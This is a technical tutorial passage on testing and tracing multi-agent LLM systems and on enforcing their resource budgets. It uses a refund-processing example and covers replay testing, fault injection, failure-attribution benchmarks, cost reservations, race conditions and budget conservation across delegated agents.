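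Some failures happen only when two or more runs of an agent overlap. For example, a customer who complains both by email and through the web form can be refunded twice if two copies of the payment agent handle the complaints at the same time. A unit test that starts one copy with an empty list of payments will miss this failure and pass every time.

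## How the assembled system is tested and failures are traced

Developers also test the five refund agents together to catch failures that unit tests miss. When one of these tests fails or a real refund goes wrong, rerunning the case often doesn't reveal the cause, because a failed run seldom happens the same way twice.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) names three reasons why rerunning a failed run can give a different result. A model can produce different text for the same input even with random sampling turned off. The outside data will also have changed. If the failed run refunded 40 dollars on order 4417, an agent in the second run will find that refund and may correctly refuse to issue another. Retries also change the sequence of steps, for example when the payment service times out once and an agent repeats a step.

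Small variations add up over a run. If a run can diverge at 20 points, and each point goes the same way 95% of the time, the whole path recurs in only 36% of runs. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a tester needs about 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replay avoids this problem by recording the answers the first time. In Chronicle, developers mark each boundary, a point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Every time a run crosses a boundary, the software saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It files each record under the boundary's name and a count, so the second call to the model is agent[2].

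In one incident in the Chronicle benchmark, the order number was used as the refund amount. In the refund system, that would mean refunding 4,417 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle. The developer might respond by adding a cap to the refund tool.

| Boundary | Original run | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent[1] | Requests 4,417 dollars | Same request, from the record | Same request, from the record |
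| refund[1] | Pays | "Paid", from the record | New code runs and refuses |
| agent[2] | Reports success | Same report, from the record | Model runs and reports the refusal |

In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. This reproduces the run and tests the ordinary code between the boundaries, but the new cap never runs. In cut-point replay, the developer runs some boundaries live with new code and takes the rest from the record. The test checks that the tool refused the payment. Because the refund tool runs live, it needs a test version of the payment service behind it.

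Chawla and Koul tested six recorded incidents. In one, a request for about $1,000 of stock became an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. The cut-point tests failed the faulty code in all six cases and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits to it. Tests that took every boundary from the record failed all three versions of the code because they always returned the original unsafe result.

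The researchers also made 192 small artificial changes to the corrected tools. Cut-point tests detected 51, and the tests that ran nothing live detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, for instance because they altered code that the input never reached. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of them let the recorded unsafe action through.

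Six cases give little evidence of how often the method works. They are not a random sample, since Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the fixes and the checks together. Even in a random sample, six successes out of six would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Each incident has only three steps, with no loops, retries or messages between several agents, and a fixed program stands in for the model. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would work on a long run with five agents.

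### When a recording no longer fits

A recording contains answers only to the questions agents asked during the original run. If a new policy agent asks the customer for a photograph of the crack, the recording has no reply, and any reply generated by the test software would be a guess. The developer can run that exchange live, use a simulated customer or make a new recording. Once a new answer enters the run, the later recorded replies become doubtful, because they were given in response to a different history.

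Chronicle detects some of these mismatches by counting how many times the code crosses each recorded boundary. If the new code's count differs from the old code's, replay stops with an error. This check misses changes that leave the count the same, such as when the agent replaces one question with another or asks the same questions in a different order. It also misses calls that the developer forgot to mark, which run live during replay.

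Recordings are therefore most useful for testing changes to ordinary code. A new prompt changes the input to the first model call, which makes the recorded model outputs obsolete. To test a new prompt, the developer can run the model live and replay the recorded tool responses, as long as the agent requests the same data. This requires many runs because the live model's outputs vary.

### Testing combinations of versions

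An integration test runs several real components together and may use mocks for the rest. A developer could start with the policy and payment agents and add the orchestrator later. Huo and colleagues recommend also running the complete system in a staging environment, a close copy of the real one, and checking the records it changed and the services it called as well as its final answer.

Each of the five refund agents has a prompt and a model. If the shop has an old and a new version of each of these ten parts, it can assemble 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different systems. Many integration faults occur when two particular versions are used together. For example, with a new prompt, the policy agent may word approvals in a way that the payment agent misinterprets under its old prompt. Six suitably chosen systems are enough to include every such pair of versions.

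| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator prompt | old | new | new | new | old | old |
| Orchestrator model | old | new | new | old | new | old |
| Records prompt | old | new | new | old | old | new |
| Records model | old | new | old | new | new | old |
| Policy prompt | old | new | old | new | old | new |
| Policy model | old | new | old | old | new | new |
| Payment prompt | old | old | new | new | new | old |
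| Payment model | old | old | new | new | old | new |
| Message prompt | old | old | new | old | new | new |
| Message model | old | old | old | new | new | new |

System 1 uses only old versions, so it covers every pair of old ones. Each of the ten parts is new in a different set of three of the other five systems, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, so any two parts are both new in at least one system. Because the sets differ, each part is also new in at least one system where the other is old.

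The six systems don't include the all-new one, which the shop should add if it plans to release it. Each system also needs repeated runs. If a bad pair causes 10% of runs to fail, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Seven systems therefore need 203 runs, compared with almost 30,000 for all 1,024. However, a fault that requires three particular versions at once may not appear in these seven systems.

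### Injecting faults

Messages between agents can go wrong on the way even when the agents' versions work well together. Fault injection causes such failures on purpose to test how the system copes. In the refund system, a developer can delay, drop, repeat or alter any message between agents in the runtime, since they all pass through it. Here are some faults in the records agent's report, with the results a test should check for.

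| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The report arrives five minutes late | At most one refund, even if the orchestrator has already asked again |
| It never arrives | No payment, and a person receives the case |
| It arrives twice | One approval and one payment |
| It describes order 4471 instead of 4417 | No payment, because the order numbers don't match |
| It omits an earlier refund of 15 dollars | A payment of no more than 25 dollars |

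The omitted refund is the hardest to catch because the report looks normal. Only a component with another source of information, such as the payment service's history, can detect the omission.

Huo and colleagues found that frameworks for building agents rarely let developers inject faults. They cite ReliabilityBench, which allows this for single agents, and MAS-FIRE, which classifies faults in groups of agents. However, they report that no existing method covers tools, memory, messages and security together.

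Researchers also inject faults to produce failures with a known cause. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the start of a successful run exactly and then insert an error. They made 12,326 failed runs this way, each labelled with the step where it went wrong.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

In a real failure nobody knows that step in advance. Suppose the records agent overlooks the earlier refund of 15 dollars, the policy agent approves the full 40 dollars and the payment agent pays it. The usual definition of the responsible step is

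*i*\* = the earliest step *i* such that correcting *i* would make the run succeed

Everything before step *i* stays the same, but later steps may change in response. The records agent's report meets the definition here, since a correct report would have led to an approval for 25 dollars. Correcting the policy agent's decision or the payment would also have prevented the loss, but those steps came later. The payment step may still be the best place for a repair, because one check there would catch this mistake and many others.

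People can find the step that caused a failure by reading the trace, but this is slow, so researchers have tried to get models to do it. Most of them use the Who&When benchmark from 2025, which contains 184 logs of failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 of the logs come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and run to as many as 130 steps. The other 126 come from automatically assembled teams and are much shorter, averaging about nine steps.

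Early results were poor. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, a model that read the whole log at once found the right step in 15.9% of the short logs, less often than random guessing did (19.1%).

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log in one prompt | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
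| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |

EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, uses the older GPT-4o. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information that led to it. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four possible causes, and the model judges which correction would have prevented the failure. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on short logs from 50% to 33%.

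*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A map of which steps relied on which others would connect all these steps without showing where the error began. Supplementing such a map with checks on how information was used raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs tested.

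The last two rows of the table come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models with a plain prompt. The percentages fit a test on 63 short and 28 long logs, about half the benchmark, so 39.3% would be 11 of the 28 long logs, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Still, newer models with a plain prompt seem to do about as well as elaborate methods built on older ones. The differences between the methods are also small. EMFA's lead over the previous best method on long logs is two logs.

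*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the highest accuracy across both kinds of log, with the right agent identified in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Its method filters out unlikely steps, then applies an existing method. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model on failures they labelled by replay and fault injection. The model beat much larger models of its time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18%, but the newer methods score higher in Liao and colleagues' table.

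Accuracy is far higher on injected failures than on natural ones. In Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of injected failures and 31.0% of natural ones, and even the plain prompt reached 78.7% on the injected failures. An injected error probably stands out from the surrounding text more than a natural mistake does. In 636 of 811 runs, the orchestrator's ledger of instructions also differed from the log only at the injected error. This could reveal the answer, so Guo and colleagues removed the ledger before testing.

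### Doubtful labels and corrected reruns

One problem with natural failures is that experts disagree about them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the system had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame, as when an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist and the agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require matching some arbitrary labels.

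Ma and colleagues instead correct the suspected step and run the system again. Their software splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, and a model picks out one suspected mistake in each part. The software then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step, restores everything before it and lets the agents continue live. Ordinary message logs don't contain enough information for this, so the researchers had to collect new runs with the full state saved at each step.

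With these corrections, 17.6% of reruns succeeded on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on a set of easier tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. Asking the model to criticize and revise its final answer fixed none of the 26 failed runs in one set.

A failed rerun doesn't always refute the suspicion it was meant to test. On the same set, the reruns confirmed 16 of 99 suspicions, partly confirmed 5, refuted 21 and left 57 undecided, usually because the agents never carried out the correction. In one case the web agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for it. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system could solve three previously undecided cases.

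Successful reruns can also mislead. Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed when at least two of three reruns succeed. If the system would succeed 30% of the time from the point where the reruns start, even without a correction, a useless correction would pass this test 22% of the time. Developers should therefore rerun from the same point without the correction and compare the success rates.

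The refund shop can reasonably use a model's verdict to decide which part of a long trace to read first, but step accuracy is around 50% at best, which is too low to justify rewriting an agent on the verdict alone.

### Releasing a new version

After a repair, the shop can run the old and new versions side by side before it switches. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of real requests, but the runtime blocks its payments and emails. Developers then compare its decisions with those of the old version. Shadow runs have the same weakness as recordings, because if the new version asks the customer something the old one didn't, it gets no answer.

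Next, the shop can send a small share of real refunds to the new version. At 400 refunds a day, a 5% share is 20 cases, so the 200 or more runs needed to detect a 10-point drop in success would take at least ten days. A large drop would show up much sooner, and the shop should stop the test after even one duplicate payment.

Each case should finish on the system version that started it. Otherwise, an old orchestrator may send a request to a new policy agent in the middle of a refund, a combination nobody tested. Each trace should record the version of every prompt, model and tool, or developers won't be able to tell which version of the system failed.

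How much to test again depends on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Code of one tool or runtime check | Its unit tests, and replays of past incidents that involve it |
| One agent's prompt | Live tests of that agent and the agents that read its output, then the complete system |
| The model behind one agent | The same tests, plus fault injection and measurements of its token use |
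| The model behind all five agents | Everything that runs a live model, including the complete system |
| The model that grades the tests | A comparison of its grades with human ones, before anyone trusts new results |

A provider can also update a model even if the shop changes nothing, so it makes sense to repeat a fixed set of live tests on a schedule. The tests are still needed when the new version scores higher on general benchmarks, as the task-allocation results in *CoCoBench* showed.

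Replays of past incidents should still pass after a model change, mostly because they reuse the model's recorded answers. Like tests with a mocked model, they can't show how often the new model makes a mistake.

Huo and colleagues advise developers to keep monitoring traces after release, with alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool calls, and to prepare a way to restore the old version. Restoring it stops the new version from making more mistakes, but the shop still has to recover any money already paid out in error.

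## How resource limits are measured and enforced

A new version of the refund system can pass every test and still cost ten times as much as the old one, for example because the policy agent keeps searching the rules after it has found the answer. To prevent this, the shop has to decide which resources to limit, count their use while the refund is being processed, and refuse any call that would exceed a limit.

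### Kinds of limit

| Limit on | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | One endless reply | The number of calls, and the history that each call sends again |
| Total tokens | Long runs | Price differences between models, and separate fees for tools |
| Money | Expensive runs of any kind | Charges the runtime doesn't know about |
| Time | Stuck runs | Ten agents spending at once |
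| Model calls | Endless loops | The size of each call |
| Tool calls | Repeated searches or payments | Long reasoning between calls, and a single huge result |
| Retries | Repeated failures | Retries elsewhere in the system |
| Subagents | Too many agents | How much each agent does |

Retries multiply when several parts of a system make them. If the orchestrator starts the payment agent up to three times, the agent calls its tool up to three times per start, and the tool contacts the payment service up to three times per call, one refund can produce 27 payment requests.

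A token limit does not count services that the provider charges for separately, such as web search. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists web searches at $10 per 1,000 as of December 2026, so 100 searches cost as much as 250,000 input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5.

Step limits control cost poorly because steps vary widely in size. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gave several agent frameworks a task with a target budget of 0.54 cents. Limited to five steps, the CrewAI framework spent 80% of the budget with GPT-4o-mini and almost 14 times the budget with Claude Haiku 4.5.

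A spending limit is closest to what the business cares about, and developers can combine it with other limits. Docker's *Budget* feature can limit the money, tokens and working time used by all the agents in a run. It sets no limit by default. A limit on each run also can't stop many cheap runs from adding up to a large cost. Chi's *How to put a budget on an agent* gives the example of a faulty script that starts an agent 1,000 times a day at a dollar each, and recommends further limits per user and per team.

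### Why long loops are expensive

An agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before. The total for *n* calls is

2,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

so 10 steps use 65,000 tokens and 40 steps use 860,000. Four times as many steps use 13 times as many tokens.

Caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores the processed form of text the model has already read and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Input on Claude Opus 5.5 normally costs $4 per million tokens. New text costs 1.25 times the normal price when it enters the cache, and each later reading costs 5% of the normal price. In the 40-step run, 41,000 tokens are new, and the other 819,000 come from the cache.

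| Input cost on Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $0.26 | $3.44 |
| With caching | $0.07 | $0.37 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by 89%, but that run still costs almost six times as much as the shorter one. A cached token costs 10% of the normal price on most of Anthropic's models and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

The discount is easy to lose. A standard cache entry lasts five minutes. If a tool takes longer than that just before step 40, the input for that step costs about 20 cents instead of 1.3 cents, because all 41,000 tokens are billed at the higher price. The cached text also has to match from its first word, so a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions makes the cache useless.

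*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that caching cut the cost of research agents by 41–80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from caching the agents' 10,000-token instructions, so the range may not apply to agents with short instructions and long histories.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached history was the largest part of the cost, even though an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one.

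They also found that costs are hard to predict. On the same task, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others. The extra tokens rarely improved the results, since expensive runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. When the researchers asked the models to estimate their own use in advance, they all guessed too low, and the best correlation between estimates and real use was 0.39. An agent's own estimate is therefore a poor basis for setting its limit.

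*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports more optimistic results. The spread between runs with the same task description was only 1.34 times, and predicting the distribution of costs took little compute. These results favour setting limits from many measured runs. Chi suggests a limit of three to five times the cost of a typical successful run. This rule of thumb has no data to support it, but it leaves room for the twofold differences that Bai and colleagues found. A tighter limit can prevent agents from finishing their work, as it did in Yang and Shi's customer-service test.

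### Reserving the cost of a call

A limit works only if something refuses the call that would break it. The runtime can do this in five steps:

1. Estimate the most that the next call could cost.
2. Reserve that amount, or refuse the call if too little is left.
3. Make the call.
4. Record what it really cost.
5. Release the rest of the reservation.

Suppose the policy agent has 12 cents left and uses Claude Opus 5.5. Its next call has at most 6,000 input tokens and may produce up to 1,000 output tokens. In the worst case, all the input is new to the cache and costs $5 per million tokens, while output costs $20 per million:

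6,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.03 + $0.02 = $0.05

The runtime reserves 5 cents, which leaves 7 cents for other calls. The call has 5,600 input tokens, 5,000 of them from the cache, and produces 300 output tokens, so it actually costs 1 cent. The runtime records that cost and releases the other 4 cents, which leaves 11 cents.

If a call fails without a usage report, the runtime should keep the whole reservation, because the provider may still charge for the call. *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a bill for about 256,000 tokens missing from the developer's own records. The developer's program retried failed calls but logged only successful ones. Failed calls may not explain the whole gap, since the program limited each call to 300 output tokens and more than 850 calls would have had to fail.

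The total can't exceed the budget as long as no call costs more than its reservation. According to Khan, that condition holds only if the input estimate is never too low, the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, and prices don't rise during the run.

### Checks before and after a call

Developers can also check spending later, or leave the check to the provider.

| Check | What it does | Weakness |
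|---|---|---|
| Before a call, with a reservation | Refuses a call that might exceed the budget | May refuse a call that would have fitted |
| After a call | Refuses the next call | The last call can already have gone over |
| Provider's limit on one call | Cuts off the output at a fixed length | Doesn't limit the number of calls |
| Provider's limit on an account | Blocks the whole account | Stops other runs too, and can't give each agent its own limit |
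| Monthly bill | Shows the total | Arrives after the money is gone |

Khan tested a Claude Sonnet 4 agent stuck in a loop of retries, with a budget of 2 cents. Three setups counted steps and two checked the cost after each call. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs. Khan's software, which reserves part of the budget before each call, never overspent. These runs used no random sampling, so they were nearly identical. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at four levels of randomness, in which the software never overspent or wrongly refused a call.

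Software may stay within its budget only because it never starts the task. With a budget of 0.54 cents, Khan's software blocked the first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 every time and spent nothing. In another experiment, an agent using the same model with no budget limit stopped by itself after spending 0.36 cents.

### Several agents spending at once

When several agents share a budget, checking it before each call doesn't stop them from exceeding it. Suppose a run has 10,000 tokens left and three agents each want to make an 8,000-token call. Each agent checks the balance, finds enough and starts its call. Together they use 24,000 tokens, 14,000 more than the run had left, although each check was correct when the agent made it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on timing.

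If agents must reserve tokens before calling the model, one of them reserves 8,000, leaving 2,000, and the runtime refuses the other two or makes them wait. This works only if no other agent can act between the balance check and the reservation. Programmers can ensure this by locking the balance. The agent can release the lock before the model call begins, so the others wait only a moment.

Khan reproduced the race with three agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69.

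| Protection | Budget | Runs that overspent | Agents that ran | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Type system | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Type system | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

Khan enforced budgets with Rust's type system, the part of the language that checks how a program uses its values. Each value in Rust has one owner. The program splits the budget into parts and hands one to each agent, and nothing else can then use that part. Code in which two agents spend the same budget won't compile. A lock prevents overspending just as well, but the programmer has to remember to use it.

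The lock and the type system also kept agents from working. Each call had to reserve 31 units. With the lock, the first reservation left only 29, so the runtime refused the other two agents. If they had waited for the first call to finish, 37 units would have been free, enough for one more call. With the type system and a budget of 60, each agent received 20 units, too few to start any call, so how a budget is divided also matters. The runs again used no random sampling, and they show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice.

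### A catalogue of overruns

Khan also collected reports of real overspending from 21 projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report whose title mentioned cost overruns. Khan searched the projects' public reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. In one report that Khan cites, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had spent $235 in four days. Another user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges.

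Two people independently labelled each case as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa = 0.84). The count of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so this agreement supports it only indirectly. Kappa was only 0.44 for the causes of the overruns, partly because many cases had more than one cause. Retry loops were the most common cause label, applied to 27 of the 110 cases, but other labellers might well have ranked the causes differently.

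The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports with cost problems and had no count of the runs that went well. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without those search terms, 12 had at least one relevant report. Only one person labelled this sample, and the sample still doesn't show what share of runs overspend.

### Oversized reservations and hidden tokens

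Khan's default method estimates a call's input from the length of its text and reserves about 4 to 6 times the real cost. Near the end of a budget, this blocks calls that the run could afford. In a test with 40 small tasks and a budget of 5 cents, the software completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and blocked the other 18. The completed tasks averaged 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more, but each required reserving about 1 cent. Asking the provider for an exact token count before each call reduces the excess to 10% at most, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

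Estimates are harder still for the many models that reason in text the user pays for but never sees. Khan writes that this hidden reasoning is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the limit on output tokens doesn't cover it. If so, a reservation based on that limit could be far too small.

The providers' current documentation suggests that this gap has narrowed. OpenAI says its output limit includes reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide, Anthropic's limit on a request also covers thinking and the response. Developers should base reservations on this limit rather than on the separate thinking budget that some Claude models accept, because Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide describes that budget as a target.

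The limit is still difficult to choose. If it is too low, the model can use all of it for reasoning, and the customer pays for a call that returns no answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, a runtime would have to reserve 50 cents for each such call, even if the model needed only a few hundred tokens.

Reservations also depend on the provider reporting token use accurately. Khan simulated a provider that reports only half of the tokens it charges for, and two thirds of the runs overspent. When the provider reported only a fifth of the tokens, every run overspent, by an average of 138% of the budget. Comparing the runtime's count with the provider's real charges after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23% of the budget.

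### Cost control for a whole run

Microsoft describes a similar problem in its account of TokenOps, its own system for limiting what a run can spend. Most tools for limiting model costs are gateways, which pass a program's requests on to the model provider. They usually count spending by API key, the code that identifies a customer's program. This may not show what each run spends, because one run may use several keys and many runs may share a key. TokenOps instead attaches the run's identifier to every call.

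In an early version, a research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate processes and each counted only its own spending, so a $2 limit for the run allowed each agent to spend $2. Every test passed because each agent stayed within $2 by its own count. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger, so the summarizing agent now starts with whatever the research agent has not spent.

By default, each process still reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger after the call. This avoids a network delay, but agents that run at the same time may rely on an outdated total. Developers can require a fresh reading before every call if they accept the delay.

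TokenOps tries to make a run cheaper before halting it. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the output limit or halts the run. Once the run reaches its budget, TokenOps blocks all further calls until a person resumes it. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so nothing the agent writes can override them.

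In 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents without cost controls to 1.4 cents with them, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 to 26. These figures don't show whether the cheaper answers were as good, and Microsoft acknowledges that its controls can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What should happen at the limit

An agent should get a warning while it can still finish properly. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for the whole job so that it can summarize its findings before running out. The countdown is only advisory, so the runtime still has to enforce its own limit.

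When a run stops, the final message should state which limit was reached, how much was used and where the partial work is. If the message doesn't give the reason, the orchestrator may treat the stop as an ordinary failure and start the same job again. Docker's software reports which limit stopped the run. Anthropic's software for building agents ends each run with a message that reports the run's token use and cost, and whether it succeeded or reached a limit. Chi recommends saving what the agent has produced and suggesting a next step, such as trying a smaller task.

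If the policy agent reaches its limit halfway through a search of the refund rules, the runtime can save the order record and the rules the agent has found, then pass the case to a person with the note "token limit reached, no payment made".

Stopping is riskier once the payment has started. If the runtime halts during the call to the payment service, it may be unclear whether the money has moved. If it halts just afterwards, the customer gets 40 dollars without an explanation. The runtime should therefore reserve enough of the run's budget for the confirmation email before it allows the payment, and let the payment finish once it has begun, even if the run has reached its time limit.

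## How a budget is divided among agents

When all the agents in a run share one budget, a single agent stuck in a loop can use it up before the others have started. To prevent this, the orchestrator can give each agent its own budget, which the agent can divide among any subagents it starts. Total use stays within the original limit as long as the amount each agent uses, plus the amount it gives to others, does not exceed its own budget.

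### The conservation rule

Under the conservation rule, an agent's own use plus the budgets it hands out may not exceed its own budget. If agent *A* has a budget of *B*<sub>A</sub>, uses *c*<sub>A</sub> itself and gives budgets *B*<sub>1</sub> to *B*<sub>k</sub> to its subagents, then

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub> + … + *B*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>A</sub>

Suppose the shop wants a report on why refunds have increased and allows 100,000 tokens for it. Workers 1 to 3 do the research and worker 4 checks their findings. Worker 1 starts two subagents.

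| Agent | Receives | Hands out | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 100,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 for its own work and 10,000 in reserve |
| Worker 1 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Workers 2, 3 and 4 | 20,000 each | – | 20,000 each |
| Worker 1's two subagents | 7,000 each | – | 7,000 each |

The amounts in the last column add up to 100,000. To prove that the rule works for any tree of agents, let *T*<sub>A</sub> be the total use of agent *A* and everything below it. We must show that *T*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>A</sub> for every agent.

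An agent without subagents uses only *c*<sub>A</sub>, which is within its budget if it obeys its own limit. Now take an agent with subagents and assume that the claim already holds for each of them. Then

*T*<sub>A</sub> = *c*<sub>A</sub> + *T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub> + … + *B*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>A</sub>

The first inequality uses the assumption about the subagents, and the second is the conservation rule. We can apply this argument to each agent from the bottom up, ending with the orchestrator. In the example, each subagent uses at most 7,000 tokens, so worker 1 and its subagents use at most 6,000 + 14,000 = 20,000, and the whole run uses at most 100,000.

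The proof assumes that every agent stays within its own limit and that an agent's own use counts towards that limit. The runtime can enforce the limit by reserving the tokens for each call in advance. If worker 1 gave 10,000 tokens to each subagent, their budgets would add up to 20,000, and worker 1's own calls could push total use above that.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that can only decrease as agents delegate, and has the infrastructure track them rather than the agents. But workers whose individual ceilings are lower than the orchestrator's could still exceed its budget together. Four workers with ceilings of 90,000 tokens each, for example, could use 360,000 in total. The infrastructure therefore also has to subtract each worker's ceiling from what the orchestrator has left.

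The rule suits tokens, money and calls, which add up across agents. Time is different because agents can work in parallel. Four workers can each have ten minutes within a ten-minute limit if they all start at the beginning.

### Returning unused tokens

When a subagent finishes, the number of tokens it actually used can replace its budget in the sum. Suppose worker 1 has a budget of 20,000 tokens. It uses 5,000 itself, and its subagents use 5,000 and 6,500. The total is 16,500, so the remaining 3,500 tokens return to the orchestrator, which can give them to another worker. The proof still holds because a finished agent can't use any more tokens.

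Retries draw on the same budget. If worker 2 fails after using 12,000 of its 20,000 tokens, the orchestrator gets 8,000 back. With the 10,000 in reserve, it can give a replacement up to 18,000 tokens.

Taking back an agent's allowance too early can let a run exceed its limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a run is limited to two payments, one for each of its two workers. Worker B pays. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The software treats A as failed and takes back its allowance, which B uses to pay again. Then A's original payment goes through, so the run makes three payments.

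A lost reply leaves it unclear whether the payment happened, however long the system waits before taking back the allowance. In Zhu and Wang's design, the allowance stays charged until the payment service confirms that the payment happened, or that it didn't happen and no longer can. If no confirmation ever comes, the run loses that part of its budget. Zhu and Wang proved that this keeps spending within the limit if, among other conditions, every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. Their tests covered simulated crashes, lost messages and duplicates, but didn't include live agents.

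The proof also becomes harder when two agents share a subagent, because the delegations no longer form a tree. If workers 2 and 3 each give a shared subagent 5,000 tokens of their own, it can use 10,000. But if both pass on a reference to the same 5,000 tokens, adding them would create 5,000 that nobody allotted. Zhu and Wang's design therefore combines budgets only if they come from separate parts of the original budget, and deducts them from both workers' budgets in the same step.

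### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines the conservation rule with a description of the job. Each contract has seven parts, shown here with an example for worker 2.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Last month's refund records |
| Output | A table of reasons for refunds, in a fixed format |
| Skills | Reading the database, but not changing it |
| Resources | 20,000 tokens and 30 queries |
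| Time | Ten minutes |
| Success criteria | The table covers at least 95% of refunds |
| Termination conditions | A limit reached, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

A contract starts as a draft and becomes active once the resources are available. It ends when the agent meets the success criteria, exceeds a limit or runs out of time, or when someone cancels it. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the total budget in reserve. The orchestrator can divide the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or by negotiating with the agents. Unused amounts return to a common pool.

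Their largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions, with and without a contract.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Agents see their remaining budget | No | Yes |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
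| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

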